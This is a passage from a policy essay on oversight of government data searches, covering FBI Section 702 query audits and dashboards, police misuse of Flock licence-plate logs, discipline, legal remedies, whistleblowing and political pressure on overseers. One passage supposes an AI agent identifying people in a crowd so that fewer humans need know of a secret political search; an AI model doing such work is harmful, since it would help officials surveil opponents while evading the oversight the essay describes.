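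The same program is much more accurate when there are already grounds for suspicion. Suppose 100 employees are the subject of complaints and 25 of the complaints are justified. The program would flag 20 of the guilty and one or two of the innocent, so more than 90 per cent of its flags would be right. A complaint from someone who thinks an officer is following her therefore improves accuracy more than a better algorithm could. In the Milwaukee case, one victim's suspicion led a detective to pull two months of a single officer's searches, which made the pattern plain.

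Fixed rules produce far fewer false alarms than software that looks for odd behaviour. If the FBI had linked its approval forms to its search system, automatic checks could have caught about 100 of the 127 violations in RISAA's first year, and lawyers could have concentrated on whether the facts justified each search.

### What the FBI's own tools do

With its first funding, the FBI's audit office paid a contractor to build two dashboards, Query Navigator and CDC Navigator. Query Navigator covers searches across the bureau. CDC Navigator covers one field office's searches and is named for the chief division counsel, the office's senior lawyer. Both came into use soon after RISAA passed. Auditors, lawyers and senior managers can use them to review and count searches in near real time and to generate reports.

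The dashboards organise the log for people to read, and the inspector general, in describing them, doesn't mention any feature that picks out suspicious users. A chief lawyer could ask why one analyst suddenly accounts for half the office's searches about journalists, but only if the lawyer looks at the dashboards and the analyst marked the searches correctly.

Another tool, Query Assistant, assesses searches before they are run. The user enters the proposed term, purpose and justification, and the program rates the risk of breaking the rules as low, medium or high and explains why. It recognises likely American identifiers and compares the proposal with past searches that the department reported to the FISA Court as improper. The FBI planned to launch it in August 2025 as a training aid.

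Query Assistant should help honest staff, who make most of the mistakes, but a dishonest employee could use it to reword a false justification until the rating dropped to low. Its developers were exploring machine learning to help users write justifications, which could weaken the review further. Reviewers learn something from how a person explains a search, and they will learn less if software makes every explanation sound alike. The FBI could limit the damage by keeping each draft, so that a reviewer could see when an analyst had tried several reasons for searching the same name.

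Full real-time monitoring will take longer. RISAA ordered a study of technology that would let the FBI check searches for compliance almost as they happen, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the resources to deploy it within a year.

No agency appears to have published a test of misuse detection on its own search logs, so the 80 and 2 per cent above are only illustrations. A test would be simple to run. An agency could have trusted staff make 100 improper searches for invented people, each with a plausible but false reason, and count how many the software flagged. Reviewers who didn't know about the test could read the same searches, which would show how often they recognise that a reason is false.

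### Licence-plate logs

A police department that shares its camera data with other agencies has far more searches to check than its own officers run. San Francisco's police began using Flock cameras in 2024. Out-of-state agencies searched the city's data 1.6 million times between 2024 and 2025, according to the *San Francisco Standard*. Reviewing those searches at five minutes each would take one full-time employee more than 60 years.

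California doesn't allow its police to share license-plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. A program can find violations of this rule by checking which agency ran each search, without anyone reading the logs. *Feds 'improperly' accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026), published by the local news site Mission Local, reports that San Francisco's police department released an audit in June 2026 that found 299 illegal searches by federal and out-of-state agencies over a year.

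The fall from 1.6 million to 299 suggests that the department had closed off most outside access by then, although the two figures may not count the same thing. Blocking the searches would also have been better than auditing them, because the software identified the agency before returning any data and could have refused all 299.

Police Chief Derrick Lew told the city's police commission that immigration agencies had not searched the data directly. The log can support that statement, but it can't show whether an agency that did search passed the results on to immigration agencies.

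Customs and Border Protection officers have also allegedly abused databases that can draw on plate readers and face recognition, according to *Surprise, surprise* (Dent, 2026), an August report on the technology site Engadget. These databases are harder to audit than a single camera network because a reviewer has to know which sources each search reached. A search that returned only a vehicle's registration is much less intrusive than one that also returned its movements and the driver's face.

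### Whether to publish the logs

Outsiders have found misuse that police departments missed. Journalists in Tiburon and EFF's researchers read logs they had obtained and found thousands of questionable searches, including those EFF linked to protests. H.C. van Pelt runs Have I Been Flocked, a website that publishes audit logs and lets people look up their own plates. In *Who Watches the Watchers?*, van Pelt credits public logs with the Milwaukee charges and the dismissal of an officer in Joplin, Missouri, in January 2026.

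Van Pelt argues that unredacted logs are the only check that works. Milwaukee's police, the state justice department, the FBI's criminal justice information division and every other department whose cameras the officer searched could have caught him, but none did. Van Pelt also says Flock has since deleted the details that made both cases possible, so similar misuse will almost certainly go unnoticed.

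The ACLU disagrees about publishing the details of individual searches. It accepts that officers' stated purposes should be public, with the usual exemptions for active investigations. But it calls the release of people's plate numbers a significant privacy problem, because stalkers, abusive partners and political rivals could use them. It would let people request their own records instead. According to van Pelt, EFF has also called for legal limits on publication.

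Van Pelt replies that the logs record what officers typed, and that police say photographing every passing car raises no privacy concern. If the logs are too sensitive to publish, van Pelt argues, the photographs must be too sensitive to collect. This is a good argument against the police, who can't easily claim that plates are private only when someone wants to check up on officers. It doesn't answer the ACLU, which objects to both publishing the logs and collecting the photographs.

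Publishing plate numbers can do harm. If police searched for every car parked near a rally, an unredacted log would give the public a list of people who might have been there, which anyone with a grudge could use against them. The written reason for a search can be just as revealing, as with the Texas search for a woman who "had an abortion".

Public logs can also leave out too much. A log that contains only times and the word "investigation" is safe to publish but nearly useless for finding misuse. Some of Flock's public logs used to replace each officer's name with a code, which let readers see that the same person had run a series of searches. Van Pelt says the company then removed the codes.

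The aim should be to hide who people are while keeping the pattern of searches visible. Van Pelt's website already does part of this by replacing each plate with an identifying number. The table shows a fuller version.

| Part of the log | What the public would see | What outsiders could still find |
|---|---|---|
| Plate, name or photograph | A code, the same for every search of that car or person | Repeated searches for one target |
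| Searcher | A code, the same for all that person's searches | One officer's habits |
| Agency and cameras searched | Everything | Searches by agencies with no right to the data |
| Date | The day, published after a delay | A burst of searches around a rally |
| Reason | The officer's words, without identifying details | Entries such as "protest veh" |
| Case code | A substitute code | Hundreds of searches under one case |

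A reader of this version could have seen that one Milwaukee officer searched for two cars 179 times in two months, without learning whose cars they were.

Codes made with an ordinary hash would not hide plate numbers, because a single powerful graphics card can try all of the roughly 78 billion possible seven-character plates in seconds. As with a commitment, the software has to mix in a secret number, but here it must use the same one every time so that the codes match. A body outside the police and the company, such as a state auditor, should hold this number. For face searches, the code would have to represent the person the software identified, not the photograph, since two photographs of the same person are different files.

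People may still be able to work out which car a code stands for. A neighbour who saw police stop a particular car might find that day's search in the log and then follow its code through every other entry. Leaving out the exact time makes this harder. Changing the codes every three months limits how far back anyone can follow a car, but it also hides patterns that build slowly. Someone also has to remove names and medical details from what officers write, which takes a large department a long time. Software could do a first pass, but it would miss some.

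Letting people look up their own plates is the best protection against an isolated political search, because a city councillor may notice something odd in an entry that a stranger would pass over. But if the website lets visitors search any plate, a stalker can use it too. Van Pelt objects to letting drivers request their own data because about 6,000 agencies hold the records, and because drivers would have to send Flock identity papers to prove ownership. A state vehicle registry could solve most of these problems. It already records who owns each car, and it could collect the log entries from every agency in the state and send them to the owner.

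Police would want to withhold searches in open investigations from publication, since a suspect shouldn't learn from a website that detectives are looking for his car. A fixed delay of perhaps six months would cover most cases, and police would need a judge's permission for a longer one. Without a limit, an officer could hide a search indefinitely by leaving the case open.

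## Consequences for misuse and remedies for those searched

After reviewers find an improper search, someone has to decide what happens to the person who ran it and whether to tell the person searched for. By 2023, members of Congress were asking what consequences, if any, FBI staff had faced for years of improper searches of Section 702 data. The FBI responded with written accountability procedures in June 2023 and revised them in July 2024 to meet RISAA's requirements.

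### From retraining to losing access

Under the procedures, if managers suspect that someone broke the rules intentionally or recklessly, they refer the case to the Inspection Division, the FBI's internal investigators, and the employee immediately loses access to FISA data. PCLOB gives the examples of searching for information about a romantic interest and repeatedly ignoring policy after counselling.

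In all other cases, FBI national security lawyers look into whether the employee was negligent. The employee can explain the search, and an assistant director of the FBI makes the decision. Penalties rise with the number of negligent incidents in the previous 24 months.

| Negligent incident | What follows |
|---|---|
| First | No access to FISA data until the employee has repeated the training and had one-to-one counselling from an FBI lawyer |
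| Second | The same, plus attendance at a Justice Department review of searches, and a lawyer's approval for every search for between two weeks and a year |
| Third | No access while an assistant director reviews the employee's whole search record, then decides whether to restore access and whether to refer the case for possible recklessness |

The second step is weaker than it was in 2023 because a lawyer has had to approve every search for an American since April 2024. The extra approval now affects only searches for foreigners.

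Since October 2023, the FBI has also counted compliance with FISA rules in the yearly assessment of field office heads, which affects their bonuses and promotions. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General could not tell whether this had improved anyone's searches.

### More than 800 cases and six findings of negligence

The FBI decided more than 800 matters under the procedures between 12 June 2023 and 18 November 2024. It found negligence in six and referred one employee to the Inspection Division. No employee had reached the second step. The published figures end in November 2024 because the FBI's 2025 report to Congress came too late for PCLOB's study.

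The simplest explanation is that nearly all the errors were innocent. Most of the staff involved had mistyped a search term, forgotten an agreed limit or misunderstood which searches needed approval. That matches what the Justice Department's lawyers found in their own reviews.

Two cases make that explanation harder to accept. One of the six employees found negligent had labelled an American as a foreigner to avoid writing a reason for the search. The search met the query standard, but the FBI treated the case as negligence even though the false label was deliberate. The one employee it referred for investigation had run several searches on members of news organisations and marked the searches as not sensitive. Investigators were to determine whether the employee had avoided the approval rule on purpose.

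Critics also point out that the FBI decides these cases itself. The Center for Democracy & Technology had little faith in internal remedies, and its *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023) reviews earlier rounds of retraining and new guidance. Outsiders can check little of the current record. In April 2026, under a court order, the FBI gave the Cato Institute 14 heavily redacted pages about violations and withheld another 14. Eddington thought even the redacted pages showed continuing negligence (*Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records*, 2026).

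The absence of any proven case of intentional misuse at the FBI is weak evidence either way. Suppose 10,000 NSA employees could search intercepted messages during the ten years in which the agency confirmed 12 cases of intentional misuse. That is 12 cases in 100,000 years of work. About 2,000 FBI users over 17 months amount to roughly 2,800 years of work, so the same rate would produce about a third of one case. The FBI could therefore have had the same rate of misuse as the NSA, and detected the same share of it, without finding a single case.

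The FBI told Senator Chuck Schumer in 2023 that earlier referrals had led to discipline, including dismissal and the loss of security clearances.

### "FISA jail"

Some FBI staff called the consequences "FISA jail". Several witnesses told the inspector general that colleagues feared punishment for honest mistakes and some had decided a search wasn't worth the trouble. The likely benefit can look small because most searches for Americans return nothing. PCLOB agrees that fear of discipline may be one reason searches fell. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes the board's concern that agents may have become reluctant to run proper searches.

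The risk of a formal finding is very small. Reviewers faulted 1.4 per cent of searches for Americans in the year after RISAA. If the FBI finds negligence in fewer than one in a hundred of those cases, about one search in 10,000 leads to a finding. Staff have more reason to fear the wait for an outcome, which lasted months for some, partly because the FBI had applied the procedures to older searches and built up a backlog.

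Suspension during that time is itself a penalty. The government's fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers*, states that everyone involved in a violation loses access immediately, which would give staff who believed it good reason to worry. The inspector general found that suspension is not automatic and that officials sometimes waive it when negligence looks unlikely.

There are signs that the fear has eased. Searches for Americans recovered somewhat in 2025, and PCLOB counted 839 sensitive searches, up from 227 in 2024. These are the searches most likely to cause trouble for the person who runs them. The FBI attributed the increase to operational need and to staff knowing the rules better. The increase is reassuring about the chilling effect, but it also means that the FBI is looking up more politicians, journalists and religious figures.

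### Telling a typing error from misconduct

A discipline system that treats typing errors like suspicious searches frightens honest staff and overloads investigators with trivial cases. The FBI now has a fast track for employees with three or fewer improper searches caused by typing errors, in which its lawyers recommend a finding of no negligence without a long investigation.

Investigators can often use the log to tell mistakes from misuse without relying on the employee's account. A ten-digit phone number has 90 variants with one wrong digit and at most nine with two neighbouring digits swapped, out of 10 billion possible numbers. If an analyst ran one of those variants of the approved number, then ran the correct one a minute later, the case can be closed. An analyst who claimed to have run a senator's number by accident would have to explain why it looked nothing like the approved one.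 Names are harder to check because a slip can easily produce another real person's name.

Investigators could check the records for other signs of intent, such as whether the employee opened the results, whether the error removed a safeguard (as a false "foreign" label does), and whether the same person appears repeatedly in that employee's searches. A mistake that lets the employee skip an approval deserves more attention than one that doesn't.

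Almost every witness also wanted a practice version of the search system, where new staff could learn to write searches without risking a report to the FISA Court, but the FBI's ageing software can't support one.

### Police officers who face criminal charges

Police departments have punished misuse of licence-plate cameras much more severely. The Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm that is suing over such cameras, lists dozens of cases, most of them since 2024, in *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026). Nearly all the officers lost their jobs and faced charges. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony counts after he allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. An Indiana deputy faces more than 400 felony charges.

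The police list consists of cases serious enough to reach the news, usually after a victim complained, whereas the FBI's 800 matters include every typing error its reviewers noticed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that police discipline works better than the FBI's.

The obvious federal charge is not available. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a Georgia police sergeant who had taken money to look up a licence plate. It ruled that the federal computer crime law does not cover people who misuse data they are entitled to access. Insiders have that access by definition, so prosecutors turn to state law, which varies:

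- **Texas.** A former officer in Katy faces charges of stalking his ex-wife and of misusing official information. Both are felonies, and he could get up to ten years in prison, according to KEDT's *Former Katy officer faces charges after allegedly using Flock cameras* (2026).
- **Georgia.** Three former officers in Macon face various charges that include stalking, violating their oath of office and breaking the state's law on licence-plate data, as the Washington Examiner's *Three former Georgia police officers charged with using Flock cameras for stalking* reported.
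- **Wisconsin.** The Milwaukee officer who tracked his girlfriend and her former partner faces only a misdemeanour, attempted misconduct in public office. He pleaded not guilty and resigned hours before his first court appearance, The Marshall Project (2026) reported.
- **North Carolina.** Prosecutors charged an officer in Mooresville with "Accessing Computers" after an audit found 31 personal searches, according to FOX LA's *Police officer arrested after using Flock cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife* (2026).

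Sometimes no law covers the misuse. An Idaho sheriff searched for his wife's car hundreds of times, and the state's attorney general concluded that he had committed no crime. San Jose dismissed an officer who had allegedly tracked a victim of domestic violence for her abuser, but nobody charged him.

Few of these laws are well suited to punishing a political search. Stalking generally requires repeated conduct, so a single look-up of a councillor's car would not qualify. Georgia's plate law comes closer, because it punishes anyone who knowingly uses the data for a purpose other than law enforcement. The Texas offence covers officials who use information for a private purpose, to gain or to harm someone. In either state, if the officer had entered a real case number, prosecutors would have to prove that the case was a pretext.

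According to the *Congressional Record*, the House's failed renewal bill of April 2026 would have made it a crime for FBI employees to knowingly and wilfully break the rules on searches for Americans, or for anyone to lie about complying with them. Offenders could have gone to prison for up to five years. Applying the false "foreign" label that the FBI treated as negligence might well have counted as such a crime.

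### Why the person searched for seldom finds out

RISAA gives only members of Congress a right to know when the FBI searches for them. The FBI must notify them promptly and also tell congressional leaders, but its director can withhold the notice if it would impede an investigation. Like the FBI's approval rules, this requirement should last until the current certification expires.

A journalist, a donor or a protester has no such right. In April 2026 Representative Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, told the House that FBI agents had searched the bureau's databases for information on a New York Times reporter. The FBI denied having searched Section 702 data. Raskin complained that the public knew of the searches only because the press had found out. The 19,000 campaign donors are worse off, because the government has not named the campaign and they don't know they were searched.

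Most people are notified of a search only if they are prosecuted. The government must tell defendants if it plans to use evidence from Section 702 against them. The Justice Department gave no defendant that notice until October 2013, five years after the law passed. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man, received his in 2014, after pleading guilty to a terrorism charge. That notice led to the 2024 ruling that searching for an American's messages requires a warrant. The judge still allowed the evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time.

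Agencies often have a good reason not to tell people they were searched. A letter telling an engineer that the FBI has read her emails with a foreign official could alert the official too. That reason is weaker once reviewers have decided that a search should never have happened. In RISAA's first year, only 18 searches for Americans lacked sufficient facts, so writing to the people concerned would be a small burden, with a delay where an investigation required one. But notifying someone whose number was searched because of a typing error would intrude on them further, because the FBI would first have to find out whose number it was.

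### Suing without proof

Americans who suspect they were searched can sue, but federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has *standing*, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people whom the Army had watched for their lawful political activity argued that the surveillance discouraged dissent. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this effect alone did not give them standing.

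The court took the same approach to Section 702 in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), again by five to four. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups argued that the government was probably collecting their conversations with people abroad, and that they had spent money to avoid this. The majority held that the feared injury had to be "certainly impending". Because the government keeps its targets secret, the plaintiffs couldn't show that, and the majority held that spending money on precautions did not give them standing.

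Claimants with better evidence can still lose because of state secrecy. In 2017, an appeals court found that Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, had plausibly claimed that the NSA was copying its traffic. The same court dismissed the case in 2021 because defending it would have exposed state secrets.

Even proof of a search might not be enough to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that those whose files had not been sent to anyone else had suffered no concrete harm. The government could make the same argument if an analyst read a donor's emails and did nothing with them. The donor would have a good reply, because courts have long recognised intrusion into private affairs as a harm. People who suffer a visible penalty, such as the three observers of immigration agents who say they lost their trusted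 traveller status, are in a stronger position.

### Complaining to a tribunal

Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which Parliament set up in 2000, hears complaints about surveillance by the intelligence agencies, the police and other public bodies. Complainants don't have to show that anyone watched them, only that their situation puts them at some risk of it. The tribunal can look for evidence itself, and the agencies must give it the documents it asks for. It can quash warrants, order the destruction of records and award compensation.

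In 2015 the UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had broken its own rules in handling the communications of Amnesty International and the Legal Resources Centre in South Africa. Neither organisation could have proved this on its own. In December 2024 the tribunal ruled that police had unlawfully spied on two journalists in Northern Ireland, Barry McCaffrey and Trevor Birney, to find their source, and awarded them £4,000 each.

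Most complaints fail, and the tribunal then says only that it has made no finding in the complainant's favour. This can mean either that the complainant wasn't under surveillance or that the surveillance was lawful. The tribunal also can't help people who never suspect they were watched. A 2016 law partly addresses this by requiring the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees surveillance, to tell people about serious errors that caused them significant harm, if doing so is in the public interest.

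In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk but required independent authorisation at the outset, supervision during the operation and independent review afterwards. Britain's earlier law failed, partly because no independent body had authorised the interception. The court also required prior internal approval for search terms tied to an identifiable person. For terms connected to a journalist, approval had to come from a judge or another independent body. The FBI's Deputy Director would not meet that requirement.

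The court did not require agencies to notify people whose messages they had intercepted. It reasoned that a remedy open to anyone who suspects interception could protect people better than one that depends on notice, provided that the body hearing complaints is independent and its decisions bind the agencies. It viewed the British tribunal favorably on this point.

The United States has something similar, but not for Americans at home. Under a 2022 executive order, people in the European Union and other approved countries can complain about American signals intelligence without proving that it affected them, and a special review court can order a remedy.

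### Reporting misuse from inside

Colleagues sometimes notice misuse that the victim has no way to detect. An FBI employee can report an improper search to a supervisor, the Inspection Division, the Justice Department's inspector general or Congress. In the intelligence agencies, an employee with an "urgent concern" can go to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether the concern is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees.

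The law forbids reprisals against whistleblowers, and the 2018 law that renewed Section 702 extended this protection to contractors. FBI staff can appeal to an outside board, while employees of the other intelligence agencies generally rely on inspectors general rather than the courts. An agency can also suspend an employee's security clearance, which usually stops the person from working. In 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the department did not give employees with long clearance suspensions the appeal the law requires when they allege retaliation.

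People who give classified material to the press have no comparable protection. Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, raised concerns through official channels about a costly programme that he believed lacked privacy safeguards, and later spoke to a reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. They dropped those charges the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

Few insiders are known to have lawfully reported political surveillance. Justice Department lawyers, not whistleblowers, found the FBI's searches of protesters and donors. Christopher Pyle revealed the Army surveillance behind *Laird v. Tatum* in a 1970 magazine article, but he had already left Army intelligence by then.

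Senior officials can also block the channel. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence, on Justice Department advice, did not send it to Congress within the required seven days. Atkinson told the congressional intelligence committees that the complaint existed, and they obtained it weeks later. Trump dismissed him in April 2020.

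## When the agency's own leaders want the search

Most people who approve, audit or write the rules for searches have a superior who can replace them, as President Trump replaced Atkinson. This matters most when that superior asked for the search.

### A secret order and an open change of policy

A minister who wants to know who is paying for an opposition campaign could quietly ask a loyal analyst to look up the donors. Or the government could publish a policy that treats the campaign as a possible security threat, which would allow any analyst to look them up. A control that stops one of these searches may not stop the other, because the secret request breaks the rules while the policy changes them.

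An order stays secret only if everyone who knows about it keeps quiet. If five people know and each has a one in ten chance of reporting it, the chance that all five keep quiet is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. With twenty people it is about 12 per cent. Colleagues who share a boss don't decide independently, so the real chance of silence is probably higher, but each extra accomplice still adds risk. An AI agent that can identify the people in a crowd and compile the list by itself might mean that only two people have to know, and on the same assumptions the chance that both keep quiet is 81 per cent.

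If leaders change the policy openly, they don't need staff to keep quiet, because nobody who follows the new policy breaks a rule. The analyst's written reason is true, and the lawyer who approves the search has applied the rule correctly.

| Control | Against a secret order | Against an open change of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data early | Works | Works until leaders extend the retention period |
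| A written reason | Fails if the searcher invents one | Fails, because the policy supplies a true one |
| Approval inside the agency | Fails if the approver is loyal or afraid | Fails, because the search meets the new rule |
| A log with a copy held outside | Preserves the evidence | Records a search that broke no rule |
| Review by outsiders | May expose a false reason | Finds nothing unless the policy itself is unlawful |
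| Penalties | Fail if the leaders run the discipline | Fail, because nobody misbehaved |
| A judge who applies a statute | Works unless the agency deceives the judge | Works if the policy goes further than the statute |
| Lawsuits and public protest | Fail until someone finds out | Can start at once |

In the United States, the Attorney General writes the guidelines for the FBI's domestic investigations. Edward Levi issued the first set in 1976, after the exposure of COINTELPRO, and required specific facts before agents could open a full investigation. His successors loosened the guidelines without a vote in Congress. Michael Mukasey's 2008 version lets agents open an "assessment" of a person or group without any factual basis for suspicion, as long as their only reason isn't speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects.

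On 25 September 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, on domestic terrorism and organised political violence. It directs the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate networks behind such violence, including their funders. It lists "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the "common threads" of the violence. The memorandum concerns violent conduct and doesn't criminalise any opinion, and the government has a duty to investigate political murders. But an agent who wants to look up donors to an anti-capitalist group can now cite a presidential policy that connects the group's beliefs with terrorism.

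That reason would not satisfy the query standard for Section 702 data, which requires a foreign intelligence purpose, but a foreign connection could supply one. In November 2025 the State Department designated four anti-fascist groups in Europe as terrorist organisations. This makes it easier for an analyst to argue that a search for an American who has exchanged messages with one of them is justified. The analyst would still need specific facts about that American, and no search of this kind is publicly known. But Project MINARET and the FBI's donor search both used possible foreign influence to justify searching for Americans involved in domestic politics.

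### The ban on political appointees

RISAA bars political appointees from taking part in the approval of sensitive searches and batch jobs. The ban uses the government's personnel categories and covers presidential appointees (with or without Senate confirmation), senior executives in non-career posts, and the lower-ranking political staff known as Schedule C. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found no violation of the ban.

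The FBI's personnel division told the inspector general that the Director is the bureau's only political appointee, so the ban on political appointees approving searches applies to one person. It does not cover the Deputy Director, who makes the final decision on searches about politicians and journalists.

Dan Bongino, who became Deputy Director in March 2025, had been a Secret Service agent, a Republican candidate for Congress and a pro-Trump broadcaster, but had never worked for the FBI. Earlier deputy directors had been career agents. The personnel division said the bureau had nevertheless appointed him to a career post, through the process it had always used for deputy directors. A federal statute lets the Attorney General, a political appointee, fill senior FBI posts without following the usual civil service appointment rules.

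The inspector general's review covered the year to 20 April 2025, which included only about five weeks of Bongino's tenure, so it provides little evidence of how the ban works when the Deputy Director comes from politics. In September 2025 the FBI added a second deputy director, Andrew Bailey, who had been Missouri's Republican attorney general until then. If the bureau gave him a career post too, the ban would not cover him either.

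There is no evidence that either man approved a search for political reasons. The ban is weakly drafted because it depends on how the government classifies a job and ignores where its holder came from. It also covers only approval, so a Director who wants a senator's name searched can't sign the form but can ask for the search and let a deputy sign.

Congress could fix the first problem by requiring the approver to have, say, ten years' service in the FBI or the Justice Department, and by excluding anyone who has recently run for office. This would turn the old custom into a rule. It wouldn't fix the second problem, because a career official also answers to a Director whom the president can dismiss. Fixing that would require someone outside the FBI to see each request. Congress could, for example, make the bureau send every sensitive search to the FISA Court within a week.

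The ban's legal basis has also weakened. Since Section 702 lapsed, the ban has rested only on the FBI's querying procedures, which should last until March 2027.

### The overseers since January 2025

Inspectors general investigate their own departments and report to both Congress and the department's head. On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed about 17 of them by email, including the Defense Department's. The law lets the president remove inspectors general but requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each removal. Trump gave neither. Eight of those dismissed sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. She did not reinstate them, partly because the president could give proper notice and remove them again a month later.

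The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, kept his post until he left for the Federal Reserve in June 2025. His former office published a detailed review of the FBI's searches that October, so the dismissals did not end independent scrutiny. But inspectors general now know they can be dismissed after writing a harsh report, and it is hard to tell from outside how that affects their work.

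On 27 January 2025, three days after the dismissals of the inspectors general, the White House removed all three Democrats from PCLOB, the privacy oversight board, leaving one Republican. The board has five seats, split between the parties, and needs three members for a quorum. In 2023 the three Democrats had outvoted their Republican colleagues to recommend that searches for Americans require FISA Court approval. Two of them sued and won in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July. The board still published its 2026 report on Section 702, but without members from both parties, its reports no longer include the recorded disagreements that made the 2023 study useful to both sides of the warrant dispute.

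The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing has lost rank. Attorney General William Barr authorised the office in 2020 and specified that an assistant director should lead it. In March 2025 the FBI told the office's staff that it would move them into the Inspection Division and abolish the assistant director's post. The assistant director resigned the next month, and an acting section chief, normally two ranks lower, took over. As of October 2025, the Justice Department had not yet approved the reorganisation.

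The case for the merger is reasonable, since the Inspection Division already investigates misconduct and the auditors had too few staff to work well alone. But an auditor who finds that a senior official has misused the system needs enough standing to take the finding to the agency's top leaders, and a section chief has less standing.

The Justice Department lawyers who read the FBI's searches work outside the bureau but under the Attorney General, whom the president appoints. Their legal duty to read every search for an American expired in April 2026. The president also chooses the Director of National Intelligence, who helps write the rules and publishes the statistics. The 2004 law that created the post requires "extensive national security expertise", as a Techdirt article pointed out in June, when Trump named the housing official Bill Pulte as acting director. Pulte led the office only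 briefly, and Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor, now holds the job.

Congress and the FISA Court also oversee these searches, and the president can't dismiss the members of either. The Chief Justice chooses the court's members from federal judges with life tenure. But both bodies depend on the government for the facts, and the government also controls when the public learns what the court decided.

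### The ruling the public has not seen

The FISA Court's ruling of 17 March 2026 reportedly found that filtering tools let agencies look up Americans without following the rules. The law requires the government to publish the court's significant opinions within 180 days, with redactions where necessary. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) explains that this duty falls on the Director of National Intelligence's office. The office missed the 13 September deadline.

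Officials had plenty of warning. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, had asked for the opinion within 15 days to inform the debate on renewing the law. The government missed that deadline, 15 May, as well, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office (*Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*). In July a senator asked Todd Blanche, now the Attorney General, in writing whether he would declassify the opinion by the legal deadline, and he replied "Yes." Before his confirmation, Clayton said only that the government was "working arduously" to release it.

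In October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote to both men, calling the delay illegal and asking them to explain it and name the officials responsible by 6 November. VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026), summarising a WIRED report, adds that the White House, the Justice Department and Clayton's office did not answer WIRED's questions. That month 23 groups, including the ACLU and conservative privacy campaigners, urged congressional leaders not to renew Section 702 while the ruling stayed secret.

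EPIC requested the opinion in October under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records. Clayton's office did not respond, and on 24 November EPIC sued the office in the federal court in Washington. By then, more than ten weeks had passed since the deadline. Such lawsuits can take years, and the certification that the opinion approved expires in March.

The government may have legitimate reasons for some of the delay. The opinion describes how secret search tools work, and the Justice Department is appealing parts of it. But officials can redact the descriptions of the tools, and the deadline makes no exception for appeals. Members of Congress can also read the full text in a secure room. Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, has read it and told colleagues in June that it would change their view of the law. But he can't explain why to voters,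 and most members who haven't read it are hearing the case for renewal from the officials who are withholding it. In a March fact sheet, those officials gave the FBI a compliance rate of 98.9 per cent and did not mention the court's findings.

The secrecy weakens the case for relying on the court alone. A judge can tell the government that it has broken the rules, but nothing happens automatically if the government then misses the deadline for publishing that ruling. The secrecy isn't evidence of political misuse, because the reported findings concern how the tools work and include no search for a political opponent. The Brennan Center for Justice concludes from the ruling that self-policing by the FBI and the Justice Department "isn't working" and that Congress should require a warrant. A simpler remedy would be for the court to publish its own redacted version on day 181 if the government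 had not.

### Britain: a minister, then a judge

In Britain, an intelligence agency that wants to intercept someone's communications needs approval from both a politician and a current or former senior judge. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a Secretary of State issues the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner then has to approve it. In an emergency the warrant can start at once, but a commissioner must review it within three working days and can stop it.

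This "double lock" also covers some searches of data already collected. GCHQ intercepts some communications in bulk. Its analysts need a *targeted examination warrant*, which requires both approvals, to pick out and read the messages of someone known to be in Britain. To read a British MP's messages, an agency normally needs the Prime Minister's approval too. The FBI's nearest equivalent is a US person query, which usually needs approval only from one of the FBI's own lawyers.

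Under this system, a minister who wanted to spy on an opponent would have to make a false case to a judge. A ministerial policy that redefined protest as a threat would achieve less than it would in the United States, because the commissioner applies the grounds in the Act, which only Parliament can change.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who leads the scheme, also sends inspectors into the agencies and publishes a yearly report. The Prime Minister appoints the commissioner for three years on the recommendation of senior judges and the Lord Chancellor. Except in unusual cases such as a criminal conviction, only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove the commissioner, a protection that American inspectors general don't have.

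The commissioners refuse few warrants, which could mean that the agencies apply carefully or that the judges defer to them. A commissioner reviews the minister's decision by the principles courts use for other government decisions, rather than deciding the case afresh. Critics feared from the start that this review would be too lenient.

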